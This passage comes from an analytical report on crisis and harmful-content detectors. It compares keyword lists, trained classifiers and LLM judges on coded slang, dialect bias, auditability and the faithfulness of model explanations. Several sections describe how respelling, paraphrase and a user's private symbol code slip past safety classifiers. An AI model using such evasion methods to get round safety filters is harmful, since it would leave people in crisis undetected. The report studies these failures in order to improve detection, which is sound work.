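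Newer work has applied this approach to language models, though not always to crises. In *Algospeak, Hiding in the Open*, Fillies, Robertson and Hancock (2026) started with 20 sentences of COVID-19 misinformation that GPT-4o had classified correctly. They altered each sentence in seven ways, including respelling and paraphrase, and at five levels, changing from about 10% to about 50% of the wording. They then tested seven language models on the resulting 700 items. In 42 of the 49 combinations of model and alteration method, detection fell significantly as more of the wording changed.

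Common respellings mattered much less. GPT-4o mini still caught more than 80% of the sentences with words respelled by swapping characters, even at the highest level. This supports the view that ordinary misspelling is a much smaller problem for a large language model than for an exact-match list. The declines from other changes are harder to interpret, because a sentence with half its words replaced may no longer make sense to anyone. Fillies and colleagues asked language models to restore the original words to check whether the meaning survived, but did not test human readers. The results also rest on only twenty sentences about one topic.

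For *Can Large Language Models Identify Implicit Suicidal Ideation?*, Li, Yang and colleagues built 1,200 test cases in which suicidal thoughts appear only indirectly in a dialogue. They did so because most existing datasets come from public forums such as Reddit, where people are asking for help, and private conversations tend to be more ambiguous. These cases test whether a detector recognizes suicidal thoughts that are only implied, which a list of spelling variants can't do. However, the cases are simulated, and people in distress may express such thoughts differently.

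### Do models understand new words or remember them?

A language model may recognise slang because it inferred the meaning from context or because the word appeared in its training data. Only inference from context will help it recognise slang coined after it was trained.

Firoozfar, Abolhasani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Surface Forms*, tested whether models could detect coded language of any kind in 2,000 posts from TikTok and Bluesky. Two trained annotators had marked 44.8% of the posts as containing some, so always answering "no" would be right 55% of the time. A model that counted words reached 68% accuracy, and so did one that counted runs of letters. The researchers had split the data so that posts collected with the same keyword never appeared in both training and testing. The models were therefore tested on terms they had not been trained on, and counting runs of letters instead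 of words barely helped.

Three large language models did better, with accuracies between 79% and 82%, when given only four examples. But the test did not rule out that the same coded terms were in their training data, so memorization may explain some of their lead. The posts also covered a wide range of sensitive subjects, and a crisis detector has to identify what a coded word means as well as recognize that it is code.

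An earlier test suggests that models do struggle when slang is new. In *Understanding Gen Alpha's Digital Language*, Mehta and Giunchiglia (2025) tested people and models on 100 expressions popular with children born since 2010, asking what each meant and whether it could be harmful, mainly as harassment or manipulation. On the question of harm, users aged 11 to 14 scored 92%, professional moderators 38% and parents 35%. GPT-4, Claude, Gemini and Llama 3 scored between 32.5% and 42.3%.

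All four models are now old. Their successors have probably learned many of these expressions, but that is little evidence of how they will handle new slang. The children also had an advantage, because the answer key relied on interpretations that young users had validated. The models saw each expression without a conversation around it, and context matters a lot for a phrase like "let him cook", which can be encouragement or mockery. A list entry for the phrase would treat both uses alike, though in one of the study's examples a player says it in admiration of somebody's building skills, and in another it ridicules a player who is about to lose.

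### A code that only one user knew

Some coded language is private to one user, so a classifier cannot learn its meaning in advance. In the Ash audit, Stamatis and colleagues describe a user who explained a personal code to the chatbot. Shapes and symbols stood for things such as suicidal thoughts and self-harm scars, and colours showed the level of risk, from intense thoughts to being about to act. Later the user referred only to the symbols and colours. The separate safety classifier did not flag these messages because they did not explicitly mention suicide or self-harm, but the chatbot recognised the code and provided crisis resources.

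To interpret this user's coloured symbol, a detector needs access to the earlier messages that gave the symbol its meaning. Neither more general slang data for the classifier nor a bigger word list would have helped. A rule that flagged the symbol for every user would raise false alarms about people who were using it as decoration. An operator could write a rule for this one user, but only after somebody had noticed the code.

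*Risk Governance for Generative AI Mental Health Support* (2026) proposes a detector that assesses every new message together with the whole conversation so far. Its classifier, a language model with four billion parameters, sorts the exchange into safe, self-harm risk or harm-to-others risk, and another component checks possible risks against clinical policies before the system escalates. Such a classifier could connect a symbol to an explanation given twenty messages before. If the explanation came in a previous conversation, it would also need some form of memory, such as OpenAI's safety summaries. The case shows that a message-by-message detector can miss an explicit warning whose meaning the user and chatbot have already established. A single case can't show how common private codes are, or whether a classifier with the full history would have understood the code in this one.

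### Adding a term or retraining the model

Once somebody notices a missed word, adding it to a keyword list takes minutes. If the new entry works independently of the others, it can change decisions only for messages that contain the word, so an operator can preview its effect by searching past messages for the word and reading a sample before switching the rule on.

Suppose a new slang word appears in 2,000 of the million messages in the earlier example, and 100 of these are true cases the written rule had missed. None of the other 1,900 had triggered the rule before. Adding the word raises the number of cases caught from 350 to 450, the same as the classifier. It also raises false alarms from about 1,000 to about 2,900, so precision falls from 26% to 13%. A narrower entry, such as the word followed by "myself", might keep most of the gain with fewer false alarms. The youth lexicon uses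 the same kind of narrowing for ambiguous words.

The weakness of this repair is that it comes after the miss and covers only the form that somebody entered.

Retraining can cover more than adding a keyword, because a transformer that sees enough labelled examples of a new word may learn to handle its other forms and the kinds of sentences people use it in. But examples are scarcest when the word is new, and if the labels come only from messages the detector flagged, a word it always misses may never enter the training data. Retraining is also slower. Gaggle's cycle, for example, is four to eight weeks.

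Retraining can also change decisions unrelated to the new word. In the invented example, the learned scorer gave the farewell message about the dog a score of 0.52, just above the threshold of 0.5. If retraining on new slang shifted the model's constant from −2.5 to −2.7, the farewell's score would drop to 0.48 and the detector would miss it. No one could spot this change by reading the new training examples. Rerunning a fixed set of paired messages after each update can expose some of these changes, if the set includes the kind of message affected.

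With an LLM judge, a developer can rewrite the prompt instead. Firoozfar and colleagues tested this by adding a written taxonomy of 11 broad ways people disguise meaning, including respelling, metaphor and emoji. They compared it with four existing taxonomies, one from research on Chinese code names for people and other entities.

| Accuracy at finding coded posts | No taxonomy | Code-name taxonomy | Broad taxonomy |
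|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 78.5% | 76.6% | 84.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 82.2% | 78.8% | 83.2% |
| DeepSeek V4 | 79.8% | 77.7% | 82.8% |

The broad taxonomy helped all three models, though Claude Sonnet 4.6 gained only one percentage point. The code-name taxonomy made all three worse, possibly because the models treated an incomplete guide as complete and missed other kinds of code. When the task was to mark the exact coded words, the broad taxonomy raised the share that GPT-5.4 found from 48% to 62%, but the share of its markings that were correct fell from 79% to 71%. A prompt is as easy to read and edit as a word list, but the effects of an edit are much harder to predict, so a developer who adds a paragraph about new slang has to retest the judge on old wording too.

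## Comparisons across dialects and social groups

A detector can work worse for some groups than for others, even when nobody is trying to evade it. It may raise more false alarms about one group's messages (a gap in specificity) or miss more of one group's real crises (a gap in recall). In a school, extra false alarms lead staff to question more students for no reason, and extra misses mean fewer students get help.

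Most of the evidence comes from detectors of hate speech, abuse and other harmful content. Far fewer studies have compared groups on crisis detection, which is a different task because it aims to help the writer rather than restrict them.

### Equal accuracy, unequal errors

Suppose a detector runs on 1,000 labelled messages from each of two groups.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| True cases | 100 | 100 |
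| True cases caught | 90 | 60 |
| Harmless messages | 900 | 900 |
| False alarms | 60 | 30 |
| Accuracy | 93% | 93% |
| Recall | 90% | 60% |
| Harmless messages flagged | 6.7% | 3.3% |

The detector makes 70 mistakes in each group, so its accuracy is the same for both groups. But it raises twice as many false alarms about group A as about group B, and it is four times as likely to miss a crisis in group B.

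Accuracy would be even less informative at realistic base rates, where missed crises barely affect it. Overall recall is better but can still be misleading. For example, it would be 87% if group B made up a tenth of the true cases.

In *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, Sap, Card and colleagues (2019) trained a classifier on about 100,000 tweets that crowdworkers had labelled as hateful, abusive, spam or none of these. They estimated each test tweet's dialect with a statistical model that links words to the census demographics of the places people tweet from. The classifier's accuracy was 81.4% on tweets in African American English and 82.7% on tweets in "White-aligned" English, the kind associated with mostly white areas. However, among tweets that the crowdworkers had not labelled abusive, it labelled 26.0% of those in African American English as abusive, compared with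 4.5% of the White-aligned ones. It made the opposite error more often on White-aligned English, giving the label "none" to 30.5% of the tweets that crowdworkers had labelled hateful, abusive or spam, compared with 4.2% in African American English.

Another of their classifiers was more accurate on African American English tweets than on White-aligned ones (94.3% against 87.5%). But it labelled 46.3% of the inoffensive African American English tweets as offensive, compared with 9.0% of the inoffensive White-aligned tweets. About 77% of the tweets in its dataset were labelled offensive, so a classifier that used that label too often would still usually be right.

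### What a blocklist removed

The clearest evidence on written rules comes from a blocklist used to filter web pages, not messages. The Colossal Clean Crawled Corpus, or C4, is a large collection of web text for training language models. Its creators excluded every page containing any word on the list, which was originally written to keep offensive words out of a search engine's suggestions. Dodge and colleagues (2021), in *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, compared the collection with and without this filter and found that it had removed 42% of the documents in African American English and 32% of those in Hispanic-aligned English, but only 6.2% of those in White-aligned English.

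These removal rates are not false-alarm rates, because the researchers did not check how many of the removed pages in each dialect were offensive. They did find that many removals were mistakes. Only about 31% of a sample of removed pages fell into largely sexual clusters, and other clusters covered medicine, science and law. Pages that mentioned sexual orientations were more likely to be removed than pages that mentioned racial or ethnic identities. When the researchers read 50 removed pages that mentioned "lesbian" or "gay", 22% of the "lesbian" pages and 36% of the "gay" pages were neither offensive nor sexual.

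Keyword rules can flag one group more often than another because the same word can have different meanings in different communities. Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber (2019), in *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets*, discuss a racial slur whose variant ending in "-a" is usually innocuous when African Americans use it. The variant appeared in about 2.25% of tweets from users who mostly wrote in African American English and 0.15% of tweets from users of White-aligned English. A rule that flags it therefore affects the first group's tweets fifteen times as often, though the rule's author may have meant to catch only hostile uses. Crisis keyword lists can have the same problem, for example when teenagers use "kms" ("kill myself") as a joke.

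A blocklist can also affect learned detectors, because a model trained on the filtered text has fewer examples of African American English to learn from. After filtering, only 0.07% of the documents in C4 were in that dialect. *Data Caricatures* (2025) extended the analysis to twelve collections of training text, using the same blocklist to identify what a filter would remove.

### From annotators to the model

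Davidson and colleagues trained a word-count classifier on each of five collections of labelled tweets, then ran all five classifiers on new tweets from users of the two kinds of English. One classifier labelled 17.3% of the tweets by users of African American English as offensive, compared with 6.5% of those by the other group. Almost every difference between the groups was in the same direction. The new tweets were unlabelled, so some of the gap could reflect real differences in how often the two groups post abuse.

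To reduce that problem, the researchers also compared tweets that contained the same word. Most of the gaps shrank, and a few reversed. Among tweets with the "-a" variant, for example, two classifiers were slightly less likely to label those by users of African American English as hate speech. But among tweets with a common sexist insult, one classifier applied that label 2.7 times as often to users of African American English. Differences in word frequency therefore seem to explain only part of the bias.

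The bias can start when tweets are collected, before anyone labels them. Researchers collected some of the training tweets by searching for terms from a crowdsourced hate-speech lexicon. Some of those terms were common in African American English, so the dialect was over-represented in the data.

Annotators also contributed to dialect bias. In the two datasets that Sap and colleagues examined, the estimated probability that a tweet was in African American English correlated with the label "offensive" in one (0.42) and "abusive" in the other (0.35). In an experiment, the researchers asked crowdworkers whether tweets in the dialect could offend anyone. Without extra information, 42.5% of the answers were yes. This fell to 33.1% when the workers saw the likely dialect, and to 30.1% when the researchers asked them to consider the author's likely race. The text was the same each time, so some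 of the original labels must have resulted from annotators' lack of context.

A classifier trained on such labels learns to repeat their errors, and testing it on labels from the same source hides some of those errors. If an annotator wrongly labeled a tweet abusive and the classifier flags it, the flag is scored as correct. The true false-alarm rates for African American English may therefore have been even higher than the measured ones.

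### Tests of newer harm detectors

Those classifiers were small models that predate today's chatbots. Newer systems often still have unequal error rates, but which group has the higher rate varies by system.

Chance and Chang (2026), in *Policy Over Purpose*, tested eight language models on 300 social media posts, 100 for each of three slurs that the targeted communities have reclaimed. Four of the models were built for moderation, including OpenAI's moderation model and Llama Guard 3. At least five people from the relevant community had labelled each post. No model reliably agreed with them, and all did worst on language reclaimed in Black communities. Being built for moderation made little difference. The test is small, and some of the moderation models could not directly answer whether a slur was derogatory. The researchers counted any "unsafe" verdict from Llama Guard as a judgement that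 the slur was derogatory, although the model might have objected to something else in the post.

In *Not Safe for All*, Kim, Choi and Kim (2026) studied text filters that screen requests to image generators. They used GPT-5.4 to rewrite 4,616 requests from standard American English into five other dialects. One open-source filter flagged 15.6% of the harmless requests in standard English, 32.4% in African American English and 43.8% in Chicano English. Its rate for Indian English was close to that for standard English, and its rate for Jamaican English was lower. OpenAI's moderation model almost never flagged a harmless request in any dialect. It caught 30.0% of the harmful requests in standard English and a smaller share in some other dialects, with 26.9% in African American English and 25.4% in Jamaican English.

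The researchers also added random typing errors to the standard requests, enough to change a numerical representation of the text as much as the dialects did. The open-source filter's false alarms barely changed, so unfamiliar spelling alone does not explain its response to dialect. But no native speakers checked the rewritten requests, so the filter may have been responding to machine-generated exaggerations of each dialect.

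Dialect can also change how a chatbot replies. In Haq and Saldías (2026), *Dialect vs Demographics*, two openly available models almost never refused a request when the instruction was in African American English or Singlish, the colloquial English of Singapore. They refused more often when a user wrote in standard English and said he was Black. The researchers suspect that the models' safety training responds to explicit identity words. But they used one instruction per dialect, both very informal, and had no equally informal version in standard English, so informality could explain part of the effect. Refusals also don't show whether a separate detector would have flagged the request.

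There is less evidence on non-native English. Haq and Saldías summarise earlier research by Poole-Dayan and colleagues, in which GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and a small Llama 3 model answered less accurately and withheld information more often when a short biography described the user's English as weak. The questions stayed the same whichever biography was used, so the research didn't test how a model handles a learner's actual mistakes.

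### The same test for a word list and learned models

Sabadin, Harding and Kingston (2026), in *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*, ran a lexicon and four learned models on the same hate-speech tests in eleven languages. The tests compare languages rather than dialects, but they measure false alarms and misses for both types of detector. The harmless sentences resembled hate speech, for instance by quoting it to object to it, and the hateful ones contained no slurs, profanity or explicit insults. Each cell below gives the share of harmless sentences flagged, then the share of hateful ones missed. "Romanised" Hindi is written in Latin letters, as many people type it online.

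| Detector | English | Arabic | Romanised Hindi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexicon | 53% / 61% | 4% / 100% | 0% / 100% |
| Toxicity classifier | 52% / 42% | 44% / 52% | 58% / 19% |
| Qwen3Guard, 0.6 billion parameters | 41% / 15% | 43% / 50% | 23% / 72% |
| Qwen3Guard, 8 billion parameters | 26% / 9% | 29% / 63% | 20% / 77% |
| PolyGuard, 7 billion parameters | 61% / 1% | 69% / 16% | 57% / 40% |

The lexicon's Hindi entries were in a different script, so it could not match anything in romanised Hindi and flagged no harmless messages. In a report that covered only false alarms, this would look like perfect treatment, even though the lexicon would have given speakers of the language no protection.

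The larger Qwen3Guard model was much better than the smaller one in English and eight other languages, but it missed more hate in Arabic and romanised Hindi. A more capable model can therefore improve the average while widening the gap between groups. PolyGuard missed hate and flagged harmless sentences more often in Arabic than in English. Native speakers separated the hateful Arabic sentences from the harmless ones well, so the sentences were not inherently unclear.

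All three authors are connected to Tuteliq, a company that sells detectors of harmful behaviour, and they argue for an approach like the company's. But the tests, models and code are public, so others can check the figures. The three guard models were also tested outside their intended task, which is to judge requests to a chatbot. The results are better evidence of differences between languages than of how well any of these models would moderate hate speech.

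### Crisis and depression language

People from different groups may also express distress differently, which would cause problems even with perfect labels. In *Key language markers of depression on social media depend on race*, Rai, Stade and colleagues (2024) tried to predict depression from Facebook posts. The sample was 868 Americans, half Black and half white, matched by age and gender, according to Science News' *Language models may miss signs of depression in Black people’s Facebook posts*. HCPLive's *I usage predicts depression severity in white but not black individuals* reports that predictions for the white participants correlated at 0.39 with depression severity. The model was more than three times less predictive for the Black participants, according to Penn Medicine.

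Models trained only on Black participants' posts still did better on white participants, with a correlation of 0.20. According to the HCPLive headline, use of "I" was one of the markers that worked only for white participants. A weighted lexicon that gives points for "I" could therefore add useful evidence for white users but mostly noise for Black users.

De Freitas (2024), in *Do "Black individuals" really display no linguistic markers of depression?*, argues that the apparent lack of markers may reflect Facebook more than Black people's language. The posts were public, and people who expect prejudice may keep their distress for private settings. The posts also gave the model little context, and the model was an older one trained on books and Wikipedia. De Freitas suggests that people may disclose more to a chatbot because they expect less judgement from it. That is plausible, but nobody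 seems to have repeated the comparison with private chatbot conversations. The Facebook study also predicted how depressed a person was, which is harder than recognising an explicit message about suicide. It gives no reason to think that "I want to kill myself" is harder to detect when a Black person writes it.

The youth lexicon for teenagers' phone entries flagged suicide-related language more often among girls, White participants, younger adolescents, and sexual and gender minorities. Bloom and colleagues could not tell whether these groups wrote about suicide more often or whether the lexicon fitted their language better. Staff had read every flagged entry from one group of teenagers, so the researchers could in principle compare precision across social groups. Comparing recall would also require labels for unflagged entries, which the researchers had for only 22 of the older participants.

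Models can also miss crises or raise false alarms because of the caller's language. *Assessing Suicide Risk in Arabic Crisis Helpline Calls* (2026) tested models on calls in Levantine Arabic. Two of them flagged every call as at risk, so their recall was 100%, but only 52% of the calls were actually at risk. Other models did better, and translating the calls into English could preserve performance. A crisis line could therefore try an existing English model before building its own, but it would need to check how indirect or idiomatic statements were translated.

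A system may also detect strong emotion but mislabel it. *Reinforcing Stereotypes of Anger* (2025) applied emotion-recognition models to 2.7 million tweets from the Los Angeles area. The models predicted more anger (a correlation of 0.27) and slightly less joy in neighbourhoods with a higher share of African American residents. Neighbourhood figures can't show which individual predictions were wrong, but a crisis system that made this kind of mistake could treat a distressed person as a threat to others, which might bring the police instead of a helpline number.

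Tests that swap stated demographic details can find bias based on those details but miss bias based on dialect. *HALF* (2025) removes signs of identity from posts about suicide risk, then makes 18 versions of each post to see whether a model's prediction changes. Each version explicitly states a different combination of gender, ethnicity and age group. Haq and Saldías found that stated identity and dialect had opposite effects on refusals, so a detector could pass this test and still treat dialects differently.

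Little research on this question uses text. *Assessing Algorithmic Bias in Language-Based Depression Detection* (2025) notes that most fairness studies of depression detection have used audio or a mixture of data types.

### Comparing the remedies

The quickest way to repair a rule list is to remove or narrow the term causing false alarms. Suppose that in the invented example, one phrase, common as a joke in group A, produces 40 of that group's 60 false alarms but is also the only reason the detector catches 15 of its 90 detected cases. Deleting the phrase would cut false alarms to 20 but lower recall from 90% to 75%. A narrower rule might keep some of those 15 cases if serious uses of the phrase tend to appear with other words. Sabadin and colleagues recommend treating a fix for one community's false alarms as unfinished until the developer has measured its effect on that community's protection.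 Adding terms has the opposite drawback. When Sabadin and colleagues restored very common words to their English lexicon, misses fell from 61% to 46%, but false alarms rose from 53% to 70%.

Developers of learned detectors can relabel the training data. The experiment by Sap and colleagues shows that information about dialect changes people's labels, but it doesn't show that the new labels are right. About 75% of the workers were white, and some may have answered more leniently to avoid seeming prejudiced. The researchers also didn't train a classifier on the new labels. Having members of the community label the text, as in the slur and emotion studies, is a more direct solution. A crisis dataset would also need clinical judgement, because a reader who knows a dialect well may still underestimate suicide risk.

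Retraining on more text from the neglected group can work very well. When Kim and colleagues retrained the open-source filter on standard English alone, its false-alarm rate on the other dialects differed from its rate on standard English by an average of 11.5 percentage points. The gap disappeared when they used equal amounts of all six varieties, and was about 0.1 points even when only 1% of the training text was in the other dialects. But the retrained filters were nearly perfect on average, which suggests the test was easy. The harmful and harmless requests came from different collections, so a model could learn to recognise the collection instead of the harm. GPT-5.4 also wrote the dialect text for both training and testing.

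*LionGuard 2* (2025) describes a small classifier trained for Singapore, where people often mix English, Chinese, Malay and Tamil. Its F1 was higher than that of commercial and open-source moderation systems across 17 datasets, so a local model doesn't have to be large. The depression study, however, found that training on Black participants' posts barely helped, so more data from a group may be of little use if the signal is weak or absent in that kind of text.

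Rewriting an LLM's instructions is cheaper than retraining it, but the gains may be small. When Chance and Chang added definitions of reclaimed and derogatory usage to the prompt, the models' explanations changed more than their decisions, so someone who read only the explanations could wrongly think the bias was gone.

An operator could also set a separate threshold for each group. In the invented example, it could lower group B's threshold until the detector catches 90 of the 100 true cases. If that raises B's false alarms from 30 to 60, both groups have the same error rates. If it raises them to 200, the detector is worse at separating crises from harmless messages in group B than in group A, and no threshold for B can match A on both errors. The toxicity classifier in the eleven-language test also separated messages poorly. Its typical score for harmless sentences was 0.03 in French and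 0.83 in Portuguese, so a single threshold made little sense. But it ranked hateful sentences above harmless ones barely better than chance, so different thresholds would mostly have reduced one type of error by increasing the other.

Separate thresholds also require knowing each user's group. Software can usually identify a language, but treating dialects differently comes close to guessing a user's race. Dodge and colleagues consider it infeasible and ethically questionable to identify an author's demographic group. Many African Americans do not write in African American English, and some people who do are not African American. A wrong guess would give a user the threshold meant for another group.

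### Whether visible rules make bias easier to find

People can find some problems in a keyword list by reading it before anyone runs it. A Hindi speaker who opened the lexicon could see at once that its entries were in the wrong script to match romanised messages. Finding the same weakness in the 8-billion-parameter model required a test with labelled sentences. A reader from the relevant community might also notice that a list includes a reclaimed word or a common joke.

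An auditor cannot find every bias by reading a keyword list. The C4 blocklist removed 42% of the text in one dialect and 6% in another, but no one could have learned this from the list alone, because it depends on how often people use each word. Nor does a list show which other words a community uses to express despair. Measuring error rates for each group is therefore a better way to find bias in both rules and learned classifiers. Rules have an advantage once bias is found, because an auditor can trace a high false-alarm rate to particular entries and test a change to each one.

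Measuring group error rates properly takes a lot of data. Sabadin and colleagues calculate that if a detector has a true error rate of 10% in every one of ten language groups, tests with 100 cases per group will show an average gap of 9.2 percentage points between the best and worst groups by chance alone. To detect one group with an error rate ten points above the others, they recommend about 200 cases per group, and about 800 per group for a gap of five points.

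At a base rate of 500 crisis messages per million, finding 200 true cases from one group would take about 400,000 of that group's messages. If the group sent 5% of all messages, an operator would have to sample eight million. Paired test messages, written by people who speak the dialect and checked by clinicians, take much less work. They can show that a detector treats two ways of saying the same thing differently, but not how many people in real conversations the difference affects.

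## What an auditor can learn from a rule list and from a classifier

An auditor of a crisis detector needs to know what policy it applies, why it flagged a particular message, and how often it is wrong. Anyone who can read a rule list can work out the policy and the reason for a flag by reading it, but not the error rate. An auditor can measure a classifier's errors without understanding how it works, but its policy and its reasons for flagging a message are hard to determine.

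### Policy, reason and error rate

An auditor who reads the four invented rules from the first example can tell, without running any messages, that a first-person joke containing "kill myself" will trigger a flag. The auditor can also explain any flag by adding up a short list of points. But the auditor can't tell from the rules what share of flags would be correct. That depends on how often people make such jokes, which the auditor can learn only by labelling real messages.

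An auditor could also read the weights of a word-count model, though a real one may have tens of thousands. A transformer can't be read this way, because most of its parameters do not correspond to particular words. Outsiders can still test it, as Krishnan and colleagues did when they found that OpenAI's moderation model tended to rate severity too high. From this result, an auditor can learn how the model tends to err, but not why it gave a particular post its score. The result also doesn't show how the model would treat kinds of post that the test left out, or how well any other detector inside ChatGPT works.

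An LLM judge's prompt contains only the policy that the developer intended, so an auditor has to test separately how the model applies a word such as "hopelessness". Some designs narrow the gap between the intended policy and the model's behavior by having the LLM answer factual questions and then using rules written by clinicians to determine the verdict.

Measuring errors also requires labelled messages, including ones the detector did not flag. Operators hold those messages and have good privacy reasons not to share them. In practice, only the operator and anyone it gives access to the messages can properly measure a deployed classifier's errors.

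### What the GoGuardian records showed

The most detailed outside audit of a keyword system examined GoGuardian, which many American schools use to monitor students' browsing. Maass, Barnett and Kelley (2023) requested records from 27 school districts for *GoGuardian*, their report for the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group. Eight districts supplied data and two more supplied partial records. Most of this material went back about five months.

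The main dataset came from a feature called Flagged Activity, which compares web pages with a list of keywords. Each row gave the page's address, the time of the visit, the keywords that triggered the flag and how often each appeared. The investigators could therefore match a flag to its cause without the company's help.

Many of the words that triggered flags were ordinary. In one Texas district, "colon" produced more than 900 flags in about two months, including some for pages about punctuation and about Christopher Columbus, whose Spanish surname is Colón. The list also included the surname "Cox" and the word "hot". The state driver's handbook triggered a flag because it mentions cocaine. In a California district, more than a quarter of about 15,000 flags in one week came from the word "unblocked", which students type to find games that get past the school's filter.

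Flagged Activity searches a page's source code as well as its visible text. A National Archives page showing the US Constitution was flagged for "bloody" and "Nazi" because its code contained the titles of two history books. In other cases the investigators could not find the keyword, probably because an advertisement or a recommended link had changed since the visit. Even when a rule is clear, an auditor may be unable to reconstruct a flag if nobody kept a copy of the text the rule ran on.

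Until early 2023, GoGuardian's software flagged any page containing the word "lesbian". The company then told EFF that it had removed all LGBTQ terms from the list, and the investigators asked for new records to check. They found that a quiz titled "Am I Gay?" still triggered flags, now for the words "sex" and "sexual". So did a page about Oscar Wilde and an article on employment discrimination against transgender people. The records showed that other entries had much the same effect as the deleted ones. Someone who read only the revised list might have concluded that removing the LGBTQ terms had solved the problem.

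History pages had a similar problem, since an account of an atrocity usually has to name it. Students triggered flags by visiting the website of the United States Holocaust Memorial Museum, the text of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 and the Wikipedia page on Martin Luther King Jr. Of 43 songs on Spotify that the software flagged in one district over a month, 85% were by Black artists. Maass and colleagues conclude that the system has a racial and ethnic bias. That is plausible and fits the earlier evidence on blocklists and dialect, but the song figure alone can't establish it, because the report doesn't give the percentage of all songs students played that were by Black artists.

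The study also has no overall precision figure. The investigators describe most of the flagged sites as unobjectionable, but they did not label a random sample, and EFF campaigns against this kind of monitoring. Their examples are strong evidence of why the rules fail but weaker evidence of how often they fail. Flagged Activity is also mainly a filter for explicit material. GoGuardian told two senators that about 10% of the 44 million alerts from its main product in 2020 were for self-harm, but those are the software's own labels, not confirmed cases.

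### The same company's learned detectors

GoGuardian also sold a learned detector, Smart Alerts, which flagged a page when the model was at least 50% confident that it was explicit. One district supplied dozens of alerts in a form the investigators could examine, and only two seemed to involve explicit material. Others came from a full-screen calculator, a search for a Miss Manners quotation and a short story by Gabriel García Márquez. The system did catch a few real searches about suicide, including one with the word badly misspelled.

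The investigators could see that the calculator alert was wrong but not what had caused it. The records listed the pages the student had visited before and after, but had no equivalent of the keyword column. The cause and the repair are obvious for "colon", whereas for the calculator a school could report the error and hope that the next version of the model would be better.

A separate learned product, Beacon, looks for signs of suicide, self-harm and harm to others. One Florida district supplied a couple of dozen Beacon alerts, most of them for plainly suicidal searches. One of its mistakes was to flag a student looking up the crossword clue "Western necktie", for which the puzzle site had offered "noose". Maass and colleagues suggest that Beacon did better because people searching about suicide tend to use specific, clear terms. If so, a short keyword list might have caught many of the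 same searches, though nobody tested one on them.

### Secret lists and long ones

EFF asked GoGuardian for its keyword list, and the company replied that only customers could see it. The investigators published a partial list, reconstructed from the words in the records. Such a list contains only words that triggered a flag, but the omissions matter at least as much for crisis detection. If a phrase is missing from a reconstructed list, an auditor can't tell whether the software ignores it or no student happened to use it.

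Operators have some reason to keep their rule lists secret, because a published list shows users how to evade it. But users already find gaps by trial and error, and an operator could show the list to an auditor under a confidentiality agreement. Outsiders can no more audit a secret rule list than a secret transformer. School monitoring companies also don't disclose their false-alarm rates, so parents and researchers can see neither the policy nor the error rate.

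Length can also make a rule list hard to audit. If any single match produces a flag, an auditor can check the entries one at a time, even if there are thousands. If entries add points or cancel each other, the auditor has to consider combinations. The lexicon for clinical notes mentioned earlier has 1,273 entries, which make about 810,000 pairs, too many to read. The auditor can still trace any particular flag through the rules, but has to test the system to predict its general behaviour, as with a classifier.

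### Dividing a score among words

Word attribution is meant to give a learned detector something like GoGuardian's keyword column. Thomas and colleagues used a common method, SHAP (Shapley Additive Explanations), on their transformer for German youth crisis chats. SHAP divides the detector's score among the words, using a formula from game theory for dividing a team's winnings fairly among its members.

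In principle, the software hides every word and then reveals them one by one, recording how the score changes each time. A word's attribution is its average effect over all the orders in which the words could appear. Suppose a detector gives these invented scores to parts of "I don't want to kill myself":

| Visible part | Score |
|---|---|
| Neither phrase | 0.05 |
| "don't" only | 0.05 |
| "kill myself" only | 0.90 |
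| Both | 0.30 |

Revealing "kill myself" first adds 0.85, and revealing it after "don't" adds 0.25, so its attribution is the average, 0.55. Revealing "don't" first adds nothing, and revealing it second subtracts 0.60, so its attribution is −0.30. The two attributions sum to 0.25, which is the whole change from 0.05 to 0.30. A message of 20 words has more than a million combinations of visible words, so the software estimates the averages from a sample of them.

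The −0.30 for "don't" applies only to this message. Without "kill myself" beside it, the word had no effect. An auditor who collects attributions from many messages can see which words tend to matter, but can't predict a new message's score by adding up those attributions, as they could with the weights in a lexicon.

Across their chats, Thomas and colleagues found that references to oneself, negation, low self-esteem and isolation pushed the model's score toward suicidal thoughts. Absolute terms and mentions of lethal methods also contributed to the score for the more severe category, which covered people considering a method, planning or preparing. These findings agree with earlier research on suicidal language, so the model does not seem to be relying on an accident of the data. The researchers used invented conversations to illustrate individual explanations, for privacy reasons, so readers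 can't check how the method handled real ones.

Attributions can be hard to interpret. In an invented chat, a teenager misspells the German for "broke up", and the attribution method gives the phrase little importance. The paper describes this in one place as robustness to typing errors and in another as a sign that the model does not fully capture misspelled language. The model may have recognised the phrase but given it little weight, or it may not have recognised it. Rerunning the message with the correct spelling would help show which explanation is right.

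An attribution also explains a score without showing that the score is right. A detector is well calibrated if, for example, about 70% of the conversations it scores at 0.7 are true cases. For both suicidal categories, the scores from Thomas and colleagues' model were too low above 0.5 and too high below it. SHAP could divide a score of 0.7 correctly among the words, and a counsellor who read the 0.7 as a probability would still be misled. The researchers also repeated examples from the rarer categories to balance the test data, so the scores do not reflect how common those cases are on the helpline. They write that the model needs recalibration before any clinical use.

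The results varied with the model's random starting weights, which suggests that two copies trained on the same chats could rely on somewhat different words. An auditor would then need to repeat the explanations for each retrained version.

### Reasons that a language model gives

An LLM judge can generate an explanation of why it flagged a message. The explanation is easy to read, but it is useful to an auditor only if it is faithful, meaning that it describes what actually produced the decision. The position paper *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) gives reasons to doubt that such explanations are faithful. A model generates its explanation by the same process that produced its answer, without access to any record of how it reached that answer. The explanation may also reflect what the user seems to want to hear.

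Asking a judge for a reason can also change its decision. In Krishnan and colleagues' test, Claude Haiku 4.5 did considerably worse on Reddit posts when it reasoned before answering. If an operator normally runs a judge without explanations and an auditor turns them on, the auditor may be examining a detector that behaves differently from the one users face.

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, found more value in stated reasons. They started from the idea that a faithful explanation should help someone predict what the model will do in a similar case. They gave 18 models short descriptions, such as a heart patient's age and symptoms, and asked for a yes-or-no judgement and an explanation. Five other language models then predicted the first model's answer to a slightly different case, once with the explanation and once without. If *A* is the share of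 correct predictions, the measure is:

gain = (*A* with explanation − *A* without) / (1 − *A* without)

If an explanation raises accuracy from 70% to 78%, it removes 8 of the 30 percentage points of error, a gain of about 27%. The measured gains ranged from 11% to 37%, depending on the model. A model's own explanations helped more than those from another model that had given the same answer, even when the other model was stronger. This suggests that stated reasons are more than plausible guesses that any well-read observer could make.

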